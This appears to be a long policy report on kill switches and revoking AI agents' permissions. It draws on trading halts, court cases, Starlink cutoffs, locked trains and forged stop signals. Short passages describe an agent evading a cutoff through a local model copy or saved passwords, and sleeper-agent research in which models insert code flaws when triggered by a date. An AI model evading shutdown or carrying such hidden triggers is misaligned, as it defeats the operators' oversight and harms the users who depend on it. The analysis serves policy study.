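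Blocking an agent's access to its model does not stop jobs the agent has already scheduled or cancel its payment credentials. If the agent can reach a model another way, such as through a copy downloaded to the same computer, it could keep working.

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch blocks the credentials an agent needs. The company told Axios that an order to cut off an agent holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", but a product of this kind can only block credentials that it controls. The agent might still be able to use a supplier's password saved in an ordinary file.

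Using both approaches would be safer than relying on either alone. In both cases, though, the operator controls the shutoff, so a regulator or payment firm that wanted to use these products to cut off the hospital's agent would have to persuade or order the hospital to do it.

### Certificates that cap an agent's autonomy

A payment firm could more easily decide whether to deal with an unfamiliar agent if someone had already tested it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would provide some of the information from such testing. Each certificate would cap an agent's autonomy, and the cap would apply only to an agent with a particular model, prompts, tools and working environment.

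The certificate's issuer could be a company, a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, or a nonprofit such as METR, which tests AI models. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the developer would store the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other agents and developers could read it.

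New tools or a new environment can change how an agent involves its user, so they can invalidate a certificate. Suppose the purchasing agent has a certificate for level 4, and the hospital gives it a tool for editing the supplier database. The developer should now apply for renewal. But the developer may not know about the hospital's change, and then the old certificate will still look valid.

Feng and colleagues explain how a developer would renew a certificate, but not how an issuer would withdraw one. As with login credentials, the issuer could publish a list of withdrawn certificates or make each one expire after a few weeks. Neither method would have any effect unless some service turned away agents without a valid certificate. A payment firm could, for instance, refuse automated payments above $1,000 from agents without one.

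Withdrawal could also affect users who weren't at fault. The certificate belongs to the developer, so if the agent stopped asking for approval at one badly configured hospital, withdrawing the certificate might stop the agent at every other hospital.

A certificate also shows only how much an agent involves its user, not how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues themselves note that an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs a user to click "approve" have different levels but pose similar risks. Companies that sold certificates to developers would have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

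### How financial markets cut off trading software

People in financial markets have dealt for decades with software that acts faster than anyone can supervise. They have built cut-offs at the broker, at the exchange and across the whole market.

Many trading firms reach American stock exchanges through a broker's connection. Some brokers used to let them send orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name, with no checks. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, banned this practice with the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). A broker must now have automatic controls that reject an order if it would take the customer past a preset credit limit, or if its price or size looks like an error. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen the limits that apply to its own software.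 The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The rule puts a control outside the trading software and makes a company answerable for it. No equivalent rule covers AI agents in general. The hospital's payment firm may check the agent's orders, but no regulator will fine the firm if it lets through an order for gloves that the hospital didn't want.

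#### Knight Capital

The Market Access Rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new trading code to only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had not used since 2003, and a signal meant for the new code switched it on. The old function did not track whether its orders had been filled, so it kept sending more.

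While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others.

Each minute of delay in stopping the system cost Knight roughly $10 million ($460 million over 45 minutes). Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Engineers trying to fix the problem then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

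Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

After this, American exchanges introduced kill switches of their own. A trading firm can send one message that cancels its open orders and blocks new ones. On Nasdaq's options markets, the firm then has to contact the exchange's staff before it can trade again. Since January 2018, European Union rules have required both trading firms and exchanges to have a similar function. A kill switch doesn't reverse completed trades. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled some of Knight's trades, but in only six stocks.

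#### Do market-wide halts calm trading?

A market-wide halt stops all traders, including those who have done nothing wrong. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, unless the fall comes in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The index reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020.

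A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied those four halts and concluded in 2021 that they had worked as intended. It found no significant sign that traders had rushed to sell as the threshold approached. However, the group included the exchanges that run the halts, and four days in a single crisis are a small sample.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a rush. It models a market in which some investors have borrowed money to buy shares. These investors can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they reduce them beforehand. Their selling lowers prices, makes them more volatile, and makes a halt more likely as the market nears the threshold.

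China's experience fits the model better than America's. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a full closure after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system that night. Share prices might have fallen sharply anyway, but the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which left little room for normal trading after the first halt.

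Stopping only part of a market can cause trouble too. SEC staff counted 1,278 automatic trading halts in individual American stocks and funds on 24 August 2015. Traders struggled to price funds when some of the shares those funds held were not trading.

Both problems could arise with AI agents. A published threshold lets people know what to expect and makes it harder for a switch-holder to act arbitrarily, but it also lets them rush to act before the threshold is reached. If a payment firm announced that it would suspend automated payments once fraud reached a certain level, thousands of purchasing agents might place their orders early as fraud rose. Markets also have an advantage over most settings where agents operate, because share orders pass through a limited number of exchanges and each order has a price and a size that software can check.

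### Amazon's attempt to keep out a user's agent

The Market Access Rule establishes who must control a trader's access to an exchange. Who must control an agent's access to websites is still in dispute, and a company that wants to block an agent may also be competing with it.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop in a user's own Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no authorisation to use the store. A browser sends a label called a user-agent string with each request to a website. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

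Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's site while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold on 17 March.

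On 4 August the appeals court overturned the order. It reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.

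Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software trade association supported Amazon, saying the ruling left it unclear when the company behind an agent is responsible for what the agent does. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied Amazon's request on 10 September. The case now goes back to the district court.

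*Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements. Amazon could have both that motive and a real security concern, and outsiders can't tell from the block alone which one led to it. A shop has good reasons to keep out software that might make fraudulent purchases, and it also loses money if its customers' agents ignore the adverts.

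Amazon lost a court order that would have made Perplexity stay away, but the ruling does not oblige Amazon to let the assistant in, and Amazon can still try to block it on its own servers. The court also noted that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service with users. This could move the penalty onto users, who might lose their Amazon accounts for using the assistant. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer, because website owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors but tend to claim more than they need.

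A website can block a particular agent only if it can recognise that agent, and agents have little reason to identify themselves if doing so gets them blocked. A law could require agents to identify themselves and also restrict blocking that serves mainly to keep out a competitor. Courts would still have to judge motives in hard cases, but websites would not have to choose between admitting all agents and punishing the people who use them.

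### The Pentagon's objection to a vendor's control

In the Amazon case, the company wanted more power over an agent than the courts would give it. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, objected that an AI vendor had too much power of this kind.

Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them. In early March 2026, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. It then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from subcontracting to Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

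The government's case is easy to understand, because armed forces that plan an operation around a tool need to know that it will work on the day. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute also says that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how war is conducted. The government's lawyer told the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

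Anthropic replied in a court filing, described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company can't see what the model is doing and has no "kill switch" or other technical means of controlling it. The Pentagon could also test each model before deployment. Anthropic added that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling the company a security risk while wanting it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

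If Anthropic's description is right, it could not revoke anything during an operation. But before delivery, a vendor can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the worry about a real-time kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two to one, with Katsas writing the majority opinion. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court relied partly on restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. The majority found "ample support" for the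 view that Claude was a national-security risk. It rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its views on regulating AI, and held that the dispute was about a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026). In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case about broader measures, including a ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the government's record "slim" in its order, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November.

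The Pentagon was reasonably concerned about depending on a model that might refuse an order. But that concern would also apply to many other suppliers, since any company that trains a model decides what it will refuse, and any company that updates one can change its behaviour. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A customer could protect itself with less drastic measures, such as a second supplier, a fixed version of the model that it has tested, or a contract that guarantees notice before any change.

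The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the AI Kill Switch Act. The Act would require the largest AI companies to keep control of their models, but the Pentagon has treated a vendor's influence over its model as a reason to stop buying from it. A company could perhaps satisfy both by keeping a kill switch for its public service and giving the military a copy the company can't access, but then nobody outside the military could withdraw that copy's permissions.

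## What remote disabling and cloud-dependent products have shown

Anthropic told the court that it could not switch off a model the Pentagon had already deployed. Makers of other products can often disable them remotely, and some have done so. Most of their machines had human drivers or operators, but someone other than the owner could stop them, as with a revocable agent.

A machine can stop working because someone switched it off on purpose, because two companies had a contract dispute, or because the company running its servers went bankrupt. Bankruptcy is not revocation, since nobody has decided to withdraw anything, though the effect on the owner may be much the same.

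### Switching off machines in enemy hands

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, by Fylyppov and Lister for CNN, reported that the thieves moved equipment more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then found that someone had locked it remotely. The owners could track the machines to a particular village by satellite positioning.

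The trade magazine Farm Equipment says the dealer, Agrotek, remotely locked the stolen combine harvesters, while The Drive notes that the reports did not identify who was responsible. CNN's account relies on one unnamed businessman, and the other reports rely on CNN, so the story is plausible but thinly sourced. The businessman also said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to help them bypass the lock, and that they could still sell the machines for parts, so a remote lock makes theft less profitable without recovering what was stolen.

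Better evidence comes from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine's army relies on it, but Russian troops also obtained terminals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), importers brought these in through third countries and registered them to front men. By the end of 2025, Russian forces were attaching the terminals to drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the lines.

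SpaceX could cut off a Starlink terminal but had no sure way to tell which side was using it. Ukraine therefore drew up a list of approved terminals, and in February 2026 SpaceX blocked the rest. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. A source in Ukraine's General Staff reported only fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Ukraine stood to gain from exaggerating the effect, and no independent measurement has appeared.

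The block also affected some Ukrainians. Troops who had been slow to submit lists of their private terminals ran into problems, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked* reports that officials updated the whitelist only once a day, so people who had registered a terminal might still have to wait for it to work.

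Even so, this was far more precise than the American order on Anthropic's models four months later, because Ukraine had listed the users it wanted to keep.

### When the provider has its own view of the war

SpaceX has also reportedly cut off Ukrainian troops. In late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk told a senior engineer to end coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (2025). Staff deactivated at least 100 terminals. A signals specialist in the region said the outage lasted several hours, and a drone expert elsewhere in the south said it lasted several days. A Ukrainian official and a military adviser blamed the outage for a failed attempt to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later recaptured the town.

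The three people believed Musk was worried that Ukrainian advances could provoke a nuclear response, a fear some senior American officials shared. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not specify any errors.

This was a separate episode from the better-known one in Crimea that month. Musk's biographer first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there, then conceded that his account was flawed. Musk says Crimea never had coverage and that he refused a request to provide it, which would be a refusal to grant a permission rather than a revocation.

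People who lost their connection near Kherson couldn't tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or something else. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations. A unit that doesn't know the cause can't sensibly choose between waiting, repairing its equipment and switching to another system.

In mid-2023, the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink coverage in Ukraine. This may have protected Ukraine from another sudden decision by Musk, but not from the US government. On 14 October 2026, during a dispute between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's military reported that drones with Starshield terminals, the military version of Starlink, were losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that this speed limit fell to 60–80 kilometres an hour the next day,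 then rose again a day later.

Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) names two Ukrainians who raised the alarm and attributed the restriction to SpaceX. Sources in the Western press said the Trump administration was behind it. SpaceX may have carried out someone else's decision, as Anthropic did in June.

Speed is a crude way to separate uses of the same terminal. A limit of 160 kilometres an hour affects fast drones but leaves command posts and most trucks connected. A limit of 60 can cut off an ordinary car. The first limit caused several operations to fail, and the second created more serious problems for the army.

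Ukraine couldn't easily switch to another provider. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) credits SpaceX's satellites with enabling Ukrainian drones to hit moving targets dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. This dependence gave whoever set the speed limit a good deal of leverage, even if they never cut off the service.

### Locks that protect a business

In 2022, Lower Silesian Railways sent some of its 11 Impuls electric trains for maintenance to an independent workshop, SPS, instead of to their Polish manufacturer, Newag. The trains would not start afterwards. Four were affected at first, according to Railway Technology. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains*, the railway eventually had its six longest trains out of service and had to reduce its timetable. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but its 20,000 pages of instructions did not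 mention one.

SPS faced contractual penalties of more than $1,000 for each day a train stood idle. Someone at SPS searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a group that had done well in hacking competitions. Three of its members spent two months analysing the software and got the trains running, according to INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*.

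Investigators concluded that somebody had programmed the trains to lock themselves. Rollingstock World lists two of the conditions as maintenance by another company and reaching a million kilometres, and adds that several trains failed to start after 21 November 2022. Some trains also stored the coordinates of rival workshops, creating a geofence that the owner didn't know about. Nobody had to send a signal to disable a train, because whoever wrote the conditions had decided long before when it would lock.

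The railway sent some trains back to Newag, which fixed them for an extra fee. Newag denies programming the locks and has sued SPS and the researchers. Poland's national computer emergency team judged the researchers' findings trustworthy, and antitrust and law-enforcement authorities began investigating. The evidence that the locks existed is therefore strong, but the evidence about who ordered them is weaker.

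The facts are less clear for solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses. On 15 November 2024, owners in the United States reported that their inverters had stopped working and were displaying a message. Another company, Sol-Ark, sells inverters containing Deye's hardware and software under its own name. According to a correction in BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, the shutdown did not affect Sol-Ark's units.

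EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor of Deye, said that unauthorised disabling had stopped homeowners' inverters and that the messages on them referred to exclusivity agreements. Deye told heise online (*Photovoltaics*) that only a few inverters had shown a message, all in the United States, and that it had not controlled them remotely. It also said that its contracts bar distributors from selling models there that lack UL certification, which shows that a product meets American safety standards.

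EG4 and Deye agree that a message appeared on some inverters in the United States, although EG4 had customers to win and Deye had a reputation to protect. Public accounts do not reliably establish how many inverters stopped, for how long, or what triggered the messages. If Deye did disable them, it used homeowners' electricity supply to enforce a contract that the homeowners had never signed. There are good reasons to keep uncertified equipment off the grid, but a maker could pursue the distributor first and give owners time to replace it.

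### A switch that nobody is known to have used

In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, checked whether buses could be disabled remotely, before this had caused any trouble. It tested a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, which blocked outside signals.

The Yutong bus, unlike the Dutch one, could receive software updates over the air. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the manufacturer also had access to the bus's battery and power controls through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could use this connection to stop the bus, but it could not drive it remotely. The cameras were not connected to the internet. Ruter has more than 100 Yutong buses, according to the Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses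 can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), and reported no case of Yutong stopping one.

Yutong says in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* that remote control is technically impossible, and that updates require the operator's approval and do not affect the vehicle's control systems. The two accounts partly concern different things, since cutting a bus's power remotely is much easier than steering it. But an operator needs to know what the connection could be used to do, and can't determine that from the maker's description of its normal use alone.

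The Yutong bus had only one route between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter could isolate it fairly easily. Ruter is also adding a delay so that its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. The delay protects against an unwanted shutdown but would also hold up an urgent safety fix.

Elsewhere, authorities have relied more on paperwork and assurances. A review for the Danish operator Movia found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk, but the reviewers used questionnaires and documents rather than testing a bus, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. In Singapore, a member of parliament asked how the transport authority independently checks that remote controls are off. The Ministry of Transport had assurances from manufacturers, and independent technical assessments were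 still under way, according to its *Maintenance, Performance Optimisation and Control Deactivations of Electric Public Bus Fleets* (2026).

England has about 600 Yutong buses. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises the government's assurance that these buses get their updates in workshops, not remotely. This is probably the simplest protection, but every bus has to visit a garage to get a fix.

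In its consultation paper *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) thinks Chinese actors are unlikely to launch a direct cyberattack on Chinese vehicles. It is more concerned about dependence on a few suppliers. Without new measures, by 2033 about 60% of Norway's buses could come from countries with which it has no security cooperation. If one supplier were then attacked or refused to provide parts, much of the fleet could be out of action. The ministry proposes that local authorities buy from several makers and countries. It says diesel buses from the same countries would not help, because the weakness is in the modern electronics rather than the battery.

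### Products that need their maker's servers

Some products stop working without any lock or command, because an essential part of them runs on someone else's computer.

Revolv made a $300 hub that connected lights, locks and other household devices, and advertised a lifetime subscription to the service behind it. Nest, a smart-home company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought Revolv in 2014 and shut down the servers in May 2016, which made the hubs useless even though the hardware still worked. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, investigated but closed the case that July without taking action, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was offering refunds.

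A company may have little choice about shutting down a product. Moxie, a $799 robot that held conversations with young children, relied on a language model that ran on remote servers. In December 2024, its maker, Embodied, lost an investor and told customers that it was closing, that the robots would probably stop working within days, and that it couldn't pay refunds. Parents had to explain to their children why the robot would no longer talk to them.

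Embodied then released software that let owners run a replacement server at home. A commercial language model still generated the robot's conversation, but the owner now held the account with the model's provider. Moxie could therefore keep working after Embodied closed, at least in households where someone had the skills to set up a server.

Bose announced that cloud services for its SoundTouch speakers would end in February 2026. After complaints, it moved the date to May, kept some functions working over the home network, and published documentation so that other developers could write software for the speakers. Owners still lost features they had paid for, but they could keep using the speakers because playing music, unlike Moxie's conversation, doesn't need a distant server.

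### What owners knew and what they could do

Buyers often can't find out how long a connected product will keep working. In 2024, FTC staff checked manufacturers' web pages for 184 such products and found no stated period of software support for 163 of them (89%). A hidden lock is worse, because the owner doesn't know to ask about it.

| Product | Why it stopped | What owners knew beforehand | What they could do |
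|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machinery | Someone locked it after a theft | Unclear | Track it, but not recover it |
| Starlink near Kherson | Musk reportedly ordered it | Nothing | Wait |
| Starshield on drones | SpaceX or the US government limited its speed | Nothing | Fly more slowly or find another link |
| Newag trains | Hidden conditions in the software | Nothing | Pay Newag or hire hackers |
| Deye inverters | Apparently a dispute over sales rights | Probably nothing | Contact the dealer |
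| Revolv hub | Nest closed the servers | A few weeks' notice | Take a refund |
| Moxie robot | Its maker ran out of money | Days' notice | Set up a home server |
| SoundTouch speakers | Bose retired the cloud service | Months' notice | Use the remaining functions or outside software |

One argument for keeping some details of a lock secret is that a thief who knows exactly how it works may be able to disable it. But that doesn't justify hiding the lock's existence from the owner. Hiding its existence also removes most of the deterrent, because a thief who has never heard of the lock will steal the machine anyway. The thieves who took the Melitopol machines may not have known about the lock.

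Refunds help only if the company has money and the owner can do without the product for a while. They would not have helped troops near Kherson. Lawsuits are slow, and people who uncover a lock can end up in court themselves, as happened in the Newag case. The more useful remedies, such as Ruter's ability to isolate a bus or the replacement server for Moxie, gave the owner some control before or soon after the product stopped.

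A second supplier gives the owner another option, but it costs money. Movia estimated that choosing European electric buses over Chinese ones in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year. Poland, which has bought about half of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, also pays for other satellite systems in case one fails. Its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, told reporters that a buyer wants the best price in peacetime and duplicate systems in wartime.

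A government can also keep products that can be switched off remotely off the market. According to SunSpec's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance*, the US Federal Communications Commission has added connected inverters made in any foreign country to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. But a domestic maker can also disable a product in a commercial dispute, and the Newag trains were made in Poland and ran on a Polish railway.

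### Why the best-known cases may mislead

Journalists are more likely to report that a manufacturer has locked a railway's trains than that a dealer has disabled a stolen tractor, so news coverage could make wrongful shutdowns seem more common than they are. Suppose manufacturers disable 1,000 machines, 990 justifiably and 10 wrongly. If the press reports 1% of the justified cases and 80% of the wrongful ones, readers will hear of about 10 justified shutdowns and 8 wrongful ones. They might conclude that nearly half of remote shutdowns are abuses, when the true figure is 1%.

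Phones provide better evidence of ordinary successes. In September 2013, Apple introduced a lock that makes a stolen iPhone hard to reactivate. Officials later reported that over the following year, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco. Other things may have contributed, and thieves can still sell phones for parts. But citywide figures are less vulnerable to selective reporting than individual stories, and these are some evidence that remote disabling can deter theft when thieves know about it. The phone's owner holds the lock's password, which also avoids many of the problems with a switch the maker controls.

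Some abuses go unreported too. The Newag locks came to light only because a workshop was desperate enough to hire hackers. Another operator might have paid for the repair and never learned the cause. Nobody knows how many undisclosed locks are still in use. The known cases therefore show what is possible and what can go wrong, but not how often disabling succeeds or is abused.

### How far machines are a guide to software agents

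If a dealer remotely locks a stolen combine harvester in Chechnya, the thief has no copy to use instead. But an AI agent's operator can keep copies of its instructions, code and memory, and restart it elsewhere within minutes. Remote disabling is therefore likely to be less effective against a determined misuser of software, unless whoever can disable the agent also controls something the copies need, such as a payment account.

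The same mobility protects honest operators. If the hospital's model provider withdrew its service, the hospital could connect the purchasing agent to another model, much as Moxie's owners connected their robots to a new server. Norway, by contrast, will take years to change the make-up of its bus fleet, and Ukraine can't launch thousands of satellites in a month. The hospital would still have to test the agent again, and might find the supplier accounts and order history harder to move than the model.

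Agents that use a commercial model are more like cloud-dependent products, since the provider can stop them without touching anything the operator owns. An agent running on a downloaded model is closer to trains and tractors, because any lock has to be built into the downloaded copy.

Such a lock could be harder to find in a model than in a train. Dragon Sector's researchers could read the train's software and identify the dates, distances and places that triggered the lock. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer could use the same method to make a model stop working properly after a certain date or for a certain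 customer, and testing before delivery might not reveal it.

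## False stop signals, and whether to obey in doubt

If a company can stop a machine with a remote command, so can anyone who imitates or misleads the company. False stop signals arise in at least three ways. Someone may forge a command that seems to come from the switch-holder. Someone may fake a condition, such as a device's position, that sets off an automatic trigger. Or the switch-holder may send a genuine command because it made a mistake or was lied to. All three have happened, and a defence against one often doesn't protect against the others.

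### Forged commands on the railways

Polish trains apply their emergency brakes when they receive a radio signal called radio-stop. In late August 2023, people with no authority to send this signal did so in several parts of the country. According to Notes from Poland (2023), false signals on the night of Friday 25 August delayed more than 20 services in West Pomerania, in the north-west. On Sunday morning, more false signals stopped several trains in the north-east, and police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a police officer. Reuters (2023) reported that unauthorised signals stopped another 25 trains on Tuesday.

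The trains' radios did not check who had sent the signal, so nobody had to break into a computer to stop the trains. They would have stopped whether the incidents were pranks, as a Polish security website called them, or an attempt to destabilise the country before an election, as a deputy interior minister saw them.

Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the track operator PKP PLK, said in a statement reported by Radio Kraków that false stops were relatively common, usually delayed a train by between less than a minute and about a quarter of an hour, and never affected safety. Poland's internal security agency, ABW, saw more danger in a later case. Its *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* describes a 57-year-old man who spent more than a year, from March 2024, stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław, and warns that he risked causing a major transport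 disaster. Both accounts may be slanted, since Merchel had a reason to reassure passengers and the agency was announcing an arrest. The harm from a false stop probably depends on where the train is.

Switching the system off would have ended the false stops, but Merchel said it had prevented many dangerous events. PKP PLK began replacing its equipment instead, which took much longer than the arrests. In January 2025 the infrastructure ministry told parliament that the company was replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could use a harder-to-imitate alarm signal (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The old system can be retired completely only when digital radio is running, and the ministry could not say when. The digital project covers about 13,800 kilometres of line. According to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026), the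 new radio reached about 1,500 kilometres by early 2026 and greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms.

American freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last wagon sends data to the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command. In July 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in its advisory *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* that the link's weak authentication could let an attacker stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA knew of no such attacks.

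The advisory came 20 years after someone first reported the flaw to the Association of American Railroads. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* gives the account of Neil Smith, a researcher who independently found the flaw in 2012. He says the association wanted proof from the real world, not a laboratory, but he could hardly provide that without endangering a train. CISA and Smith still disagree about how easy a large attack would be. About 70,000 devices need upgrading, and the industry expected to start in 2026. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says it plans no software fix, because the weakness is in the shared protocol, not its own product.

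A company can update a software agent much faster than a railway can replace 70,000 devices. But an agent that works with many outside services also depends on shared protocols, which no company can fix alone. Building authentication into stop signals is therefore much easier before thousands of companies rely on them.

### Forged conditions near the Kremlin

In 2016, satellite navigation devices in central Moscow sometimes placed their users at Vnukovo airport, roughly 30 kilometres away. Grigory Bakunov, a Russian programmer, carried several receivers around the area. He found that the false signal grew stronger as he approached the Kremlin walls, according to CNN (2016).

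The Moscow Times (2016) reported Bakunov's guess that the false signals at the Kremlin were aimed at drones. If a drone there receives a signal that places it at Vnukovo airport, its airport geofence grounds it. The German broadcaster DW later reported on a study of false positions around Russia by C4ADS, a Washington group. Ships in the Black Sea often appeared to be at nearby airports, and an expert suggested the same explanation. The choice of airports fits this explanation well, but it remains an inference.

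Nobody sent these drones a command, so checking the sender of commands would not have revealed the problem. The geofence applied a sensible rule to a false position. The false signal also disrupted every other receiver in the area, including those people were using for street directions. Forgery can also make a device appear to be somewhere harmless, allowing it to enter a zone where it should have been stopped.

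This method would do less today in countries where DJI has turned its no-fly zones into warnings that pilots can dismiss, because a less powerful trigger is less useful to a forger.

The hospital's purchasing agent also has triggers that rely on outside data, though not on a position that someone could forge. Someone who falsely added a rival's infusion pump to the hospital's copy of the regulator's list of faulty equipment could stop the agent from buying that pump, even though nobody had ordered a stop.

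### Genuine commands from people who were deceived

American technology companies normally require a warrant or subpoena before they give police information about a customer. In an emergency, police can instead send an emergency data request, which needs no court order. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that criminals were breaking into police and government email accounts and sending such requests from them.

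*Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (Claims Journal, 2022) cites three people who said that in mid-2021 the companies gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police. Apple's guidelines said it might contact the supervisor of an official who requested data. After the reports, Senator Ron Wyden asked technology companies and federal agencies how often such impersonation happened.

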